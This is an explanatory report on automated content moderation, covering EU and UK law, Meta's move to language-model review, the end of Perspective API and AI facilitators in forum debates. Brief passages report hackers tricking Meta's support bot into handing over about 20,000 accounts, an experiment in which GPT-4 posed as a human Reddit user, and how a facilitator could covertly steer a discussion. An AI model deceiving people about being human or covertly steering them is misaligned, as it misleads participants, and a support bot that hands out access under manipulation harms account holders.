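*All DSA Articles*, an unofficial index, notes that Article 19 exempts micro and small platforms, such as small forums, from most of the platform-specific obligations. They are exempt from the rules on the complaints system and the dispute bodies, but they must still give reasons for their decisions.

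The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has no general exemption for small forums, so even they must accept complaints from users whose posts they removed as illegal. For posts that only broke a forum's own rules, the duty to hear complaints falls mainly on the largest services. The Act has no equivalent of Article 20(6) or of the EU's dispute bodies. It does require a forum's terms to tell users that they can sue for breach of contract if the forum removes a post in breach of those terms, but few people would go to court over a minor post.

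### Meta hands review to language models

The largest test of these arrangements is under way at Meta. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced on March 19 that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies for review. Those companies include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

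Meta reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also said they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages. Meta selected the test areas, mostly scams, impersonation and solicitation, so the results don't show how well the systems judge a political argument or a joke.

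In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to deploy a system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and to compare its decisions with those of the most experienced reviewers. People would still make the final decision on appeals against losing an account. Users could also appeal against the removal of a single post, but Meta did not promise that a person would decide those appeals.

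NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) reports that the cuts came in May. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers. According to a summary of that report in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the plan is for models to handle nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. This would reportedly save billions of dollars, though Meta denied that money was the motive.

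Some coverage exaggerated this plan. The 90% in the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, is a share of tasks rather than staff. If models take the quick cases and people keep the slow ones, automating 90% of the tasks removes much less than 90% of the work.

In June, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cited an insider who said the models still removed or hid harmless content and had too little oversight for such a quick rollout. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who had wrongly lost Facebook or Instagram accounts often found they could appeal only to more AI.

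This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's promise about final decisions. A person may decide the appeals that get that far, while automated support keeps many users from getting there. Meta's AI support assistant can explain why a post came down and list the options for appeal, and it usually replies within five seconds. But the Digital Services Act also calls for a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. Security is another reason not to rely on automation alone. Hutchinson notes that hackers tricked Meta's support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts.

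*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) describes further complaints from Meta employees, which the Guardian published on November 25. According to this account, some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and others no longer existed. Employees said that the models struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said mistakes had become harder to fix, even for users who knew someone at the company.

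Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users can appeal, and called claims of political bias in its enforcement baseless.

### How both accounts could be true

The employees describe the cases they see, which are disproportionately the ones that went wrong. Meta's figures are averages, and the company has a commercial interest in them. But the two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a system can make fewer mistakes while leaving more of them uncorrected.

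Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 100 posts and the platform restores half of them on appeal, so 50 stay down. A model that makes 13% fewer mistakes wrongly removes 87. If the platform restores only 40% of those, about 52 stay down. In this example, the model leaves users worse off whenever the platform restores less than about 43% of the posts it wrongly removes.

The phrase "13% fewer mistakes" is also ambiguous. Meta put precision on Facebook at just over 90% in late 2025, so suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. A model that finds 10% more violations would correctly remove 990. If the number of wrong removals falls by 13%, there are 87. If the share of removals that are wrong falls by 13%, from 10% to 8.7%, there are about 94, because the model removes more posts overall. "Mistakes" could also include violations the reviewers missed, in which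 case neither calculation applies.

The date of the tests also matters, because replacing the model can change many rulings. In June, heise online had already reported the same two figures, 13% and 10%, when Meta was telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta tested Muse Spark and got the same result or repeated figures for an earlier model.

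To let others check either account, Meta would have to publish:

- How many posts the models ruled on without a person, for each rule, language and format.
- How it chose the test posts, who decided the right answers, and which version of which model it tested. Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. If similar decisions also serve as the right answers, the test partly measures imitation.
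- Wrong removals and missed violations as separate counts, for the model and for people ruling on the same posts. An overall average could hide a model that is better in English and worse in Arabic.
- How many users appealed, how many of those appeals a person decided, how long they took and how many succeeded, along with an audit of removals that nobody appealed.
- The number of reviewers for each language before and after the cuts.

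EU law already requires the largest platforms to report, for each official EU language, indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and the number of their moderators. Those reports don't have to compare the model with people on the same posts, and they leave out languages such as Hindi and Urdu.

Outsiders also need to know when a company changes how it measures violations. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta said that 0.09–0.11% of Instagram views included adult nudity or sexual activity, up from 0.06–0.07%. It attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Meta has since begun to use AI to help measure how common violations are. If the figure falls next time, there may be fewer violations, or the new system may detect fewer of them.

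### What the critics want

The Oversight Board, a group of human rights experts that Meta set up to review its moderation, has mostly welcomed the change. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, published in March by its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, lists possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure to horrific material for human reviewers. The co-chairs also warned about sarcasm, coded language, bias and fast-moving crises, and urged Meta to publish the results of its tests, including attempts to make the systems fail. They think moderation needs independent oversight whether people or machines do it.

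On October 1, the Oversight Board opened a study that will produce guidance for the whole industry. It asked for public comments on how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when cases should go to a person, how appeals should work and how to audit the systems. The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to check claims that nobody else can. Readers will have to trust its conclusions unless Meta lets the Board publish the supporting figures.

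The Board's influence over Meta's wider policies is also limited. Meta reports that it has committed to implementing, or "exploring the feasibility" of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it has answered. Exploring feasibility is a much weaker commitment, and the combined percentage doesn't show how often Meta made each.

York and McSherry, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, make eight recommendations for tighter limits on automation. They want software to help human moderators rather than replace them, for example by flagging and sorting posts. They say companies should disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, assess its effect on human rights and hold outside vendors to the same standards. They want people to decide appeals promptly and users to be able to supply context. York and McSherry also ask lawmakers not to mandate automation, even indirectly,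 and not to dictate designs that favour or disfavour particular speech.

The demand for human decisions on appeals goes further than the Digital Services Act, which requires only that appeal decisions have human supervision and not rely solely on automation. It also goes further than the position the Board's co-chairs took in March. They could accept a model that removes most posts by itself as long as independent auditors can examine it. York and McSherry's first recommendation would rule out such a model even if the audit went well.

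Requiring human review of each appeal seems reasonable, because appeals are far fewer than rulings and platforms could afford it. Requiring it for each removal is harder to defend, because it would help little with spam and would expose more reviewers to the material that automation can spare them. EFF accepts that models might become more accurate and reduce excessive removals, though it considers this unproven.

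Groups that want stricter enforcement worry more about posts that stay up. In its comment to the Board, CyberWell asks whether models will recognise hate in usernames, audio and comments as well as posts, and whether they will recognise it when users present it as a joke. It also objects that platforms are lenient with accounts that have large followings, even when those accounts repeatedly spread hate.

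APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that staff cuts could leave minorities in the region exposed. It describes a 2024 investigation in which Meta approved 14 of 22 test advertisements containing anti-Muslim abuse and incitement, then three more after small changes. Before the 2018 riots in Sri Lanka, Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala. These failures happened under the older mix of people and classifiers. They are good evidence that Meta neglected these languages, but not that language models would do worse than the two Sinhala reviewers.

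Published error rates would help all the critics, but CyberWell worries more about missed hate and EFF more about wrongful removals, so they would probably want different thresholds for the same model. Extra checks before acting against large accounts create a similar conflict, because they can protect a journalist from a wrongful ban but also delay action against someone who spreads hate to millions.

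They could also disagree about legislation. A law with short deadlines and heavy fines for leaving illegal posts up can make automation unavoidable without mentioning it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms turned to increasingly automated systems around the time of Germany's 2017 law on removing clearly illegal content. This supports EFF's warning about indirect mandates, although the volume of posts was also pushing platforms to automate. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* adds that advocates and lawmakers have called for more automation, or less, without understanding exactly what they were asking for, partly because platforms withheld the details.

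### When one company owns the measure

Many organisations have relied on one company's toxicity-scoring service, Perspective API, which closes on December 31. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times used it.

Researchers also came to rely on the service. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to help evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion, and 29 to filter training data. Most of the others used it as a baseline for comparing classifiers.

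Jigsaw retrained the system without giving users version numbers or a full record of changes. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although their text was the same. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a toxicity ranking, so a developer could have risen in the ranking without improving its model.

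Some researchers also used Perspective scores both to label training data and to grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly scored a dialect as toxic, a model that learned the same mistake would get a good grade. A platform that uses one model both to remove posts and to estimate how many violations remain has the same problem, because the estimate will leave out the violations the model missed.

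After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements made with it. The trial of private chatbot conversations on Reddit and the second Nextdoor trial both depended on Perspective scores. Other researchers could rerun either trial with a new classifier, but they would struggle to tell whether a different result came from the participants or from the classifier.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which will let researchers compare a replacement with the old service. They also propose ten requirements for a successor, including separate results for each language, outside audits and funding from several institutions. No existing classifier meets the first two, which are fixed versions and a clear statement of what the tool measures. Detoxify, the main open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's own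 data. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without renaming it, so switching to that service would recreate the dependence.

Jigsaw also deserves some credit. It published more about its system than most competitors, including evidence of bias, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly why its faults are so well documented. They ask Jigsaw to release the models and labelling instructions, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it. In 2022, Meta similarly transferred Dynabench, a benchmarking platform, to the non-profit MLCommons.

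A forum that still uses Perspective should score a sample of its own labelled posts before the end of the month and keep the results. It can then run the replacement on the same posts and choose a new threshold.

### Disclosure, consent and steering by facilitators

Legal remedies for wrong removals don't help much when a model facilitates a discussion badly. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons and hear complaints when they restrict a post or an account. If a model summarises the cycle-lane discussion and leaves out Ruth's point about lorries, it hasn't restricted anything, so she has no decision to appeal.

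The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious from context, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. This duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The EU postponed some other parts of the Act, but it deferred only certain transparency duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). Developers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking the content those systems generate, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* (2026).

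A forum owner who builds a facilitator on a rented model and runs it under the forum's name would probably count as its provider. Relying on the exception for obvious cases would be risky, especially when labeling every message takes almost no effort. A bot called "Helper" that writes fluent, friendly messages could easily pass for a volunteer. The early experiment that told GPT-4 to write as a real human Reddit user would be a plain breach if repeated on an EU forum today without telling participants.

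Disclosure is less straightforward when a model suggests rewordings. If a model softens Daniel's message to Ruth before he sends it, Daniel has to know he is dealing with a model. The duty to disclose direct interaction doesn't clearly extend to Ruth, who is dealing with Daniel. The forum should still tell everyone that the tool exists, because Ruth may judge Daniel's courtesy differently if she learns about it later.

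Someone can know that the facilitator is a machine and still not want it in the conversation, so disclosure doesn't amount to consent. Consent is difficult in a public thread because one participant can't opt out of a message that everyone else sees. A forum could let whoever starts a thread choose whether to allow a facilitator, and let individuals hide its messages and refuse private ones. The forum should also tell people if it sends their posts to an outside company. These measures don't give every participant a veto, but they leave people somewhere to talk without the model.

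The facilitator's neutrality depends on who runs the forum as well as on the model. If the town council runs it, the body that proposed the cycle lane also controls the facilitator. Ruth might distrust even a fair summary. The council could also influence the discussion by adding one sentence to the prompt. For example, an instruction to keep the conversation constructive and focused on how to build the lane would rule out discussing whether to build it.

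A facilitator can steer people without stating an opinion or saying anything false. In a debate over a bike lane, it can ask shopkeepers for evidence but cyclists only for their experiences, invite only one side's quiet members to speak, or offer a compromise before anyone has argued against the lane. Participants can't learn this from a label saying "AI". They would need to compare many messages to notice the pattern, and each of them sees only a few threads.

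The owner can make such steering easier to detect by publishing the facilitator's instructions and keeping a public log of its messages and any changes to its prompt. Before using the facilitator, the owner can test it on old threads with the two sides' positions swapped. If it asks only opponents of the lane for evidence in the original thread and only supporters in the swapped one, it may be reacting to how those people argued. If it asks only opponents both times, it is biased towards the lane.

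Somebody also needs the authority to correct it. On the cycle-lane forum, that could be a named volunteer who doesn't work for the council, can switch the facilitator off and can post a correction as prominently as the original summary. Ruth could then write to them about the missing lorries while the discussion is still going on.
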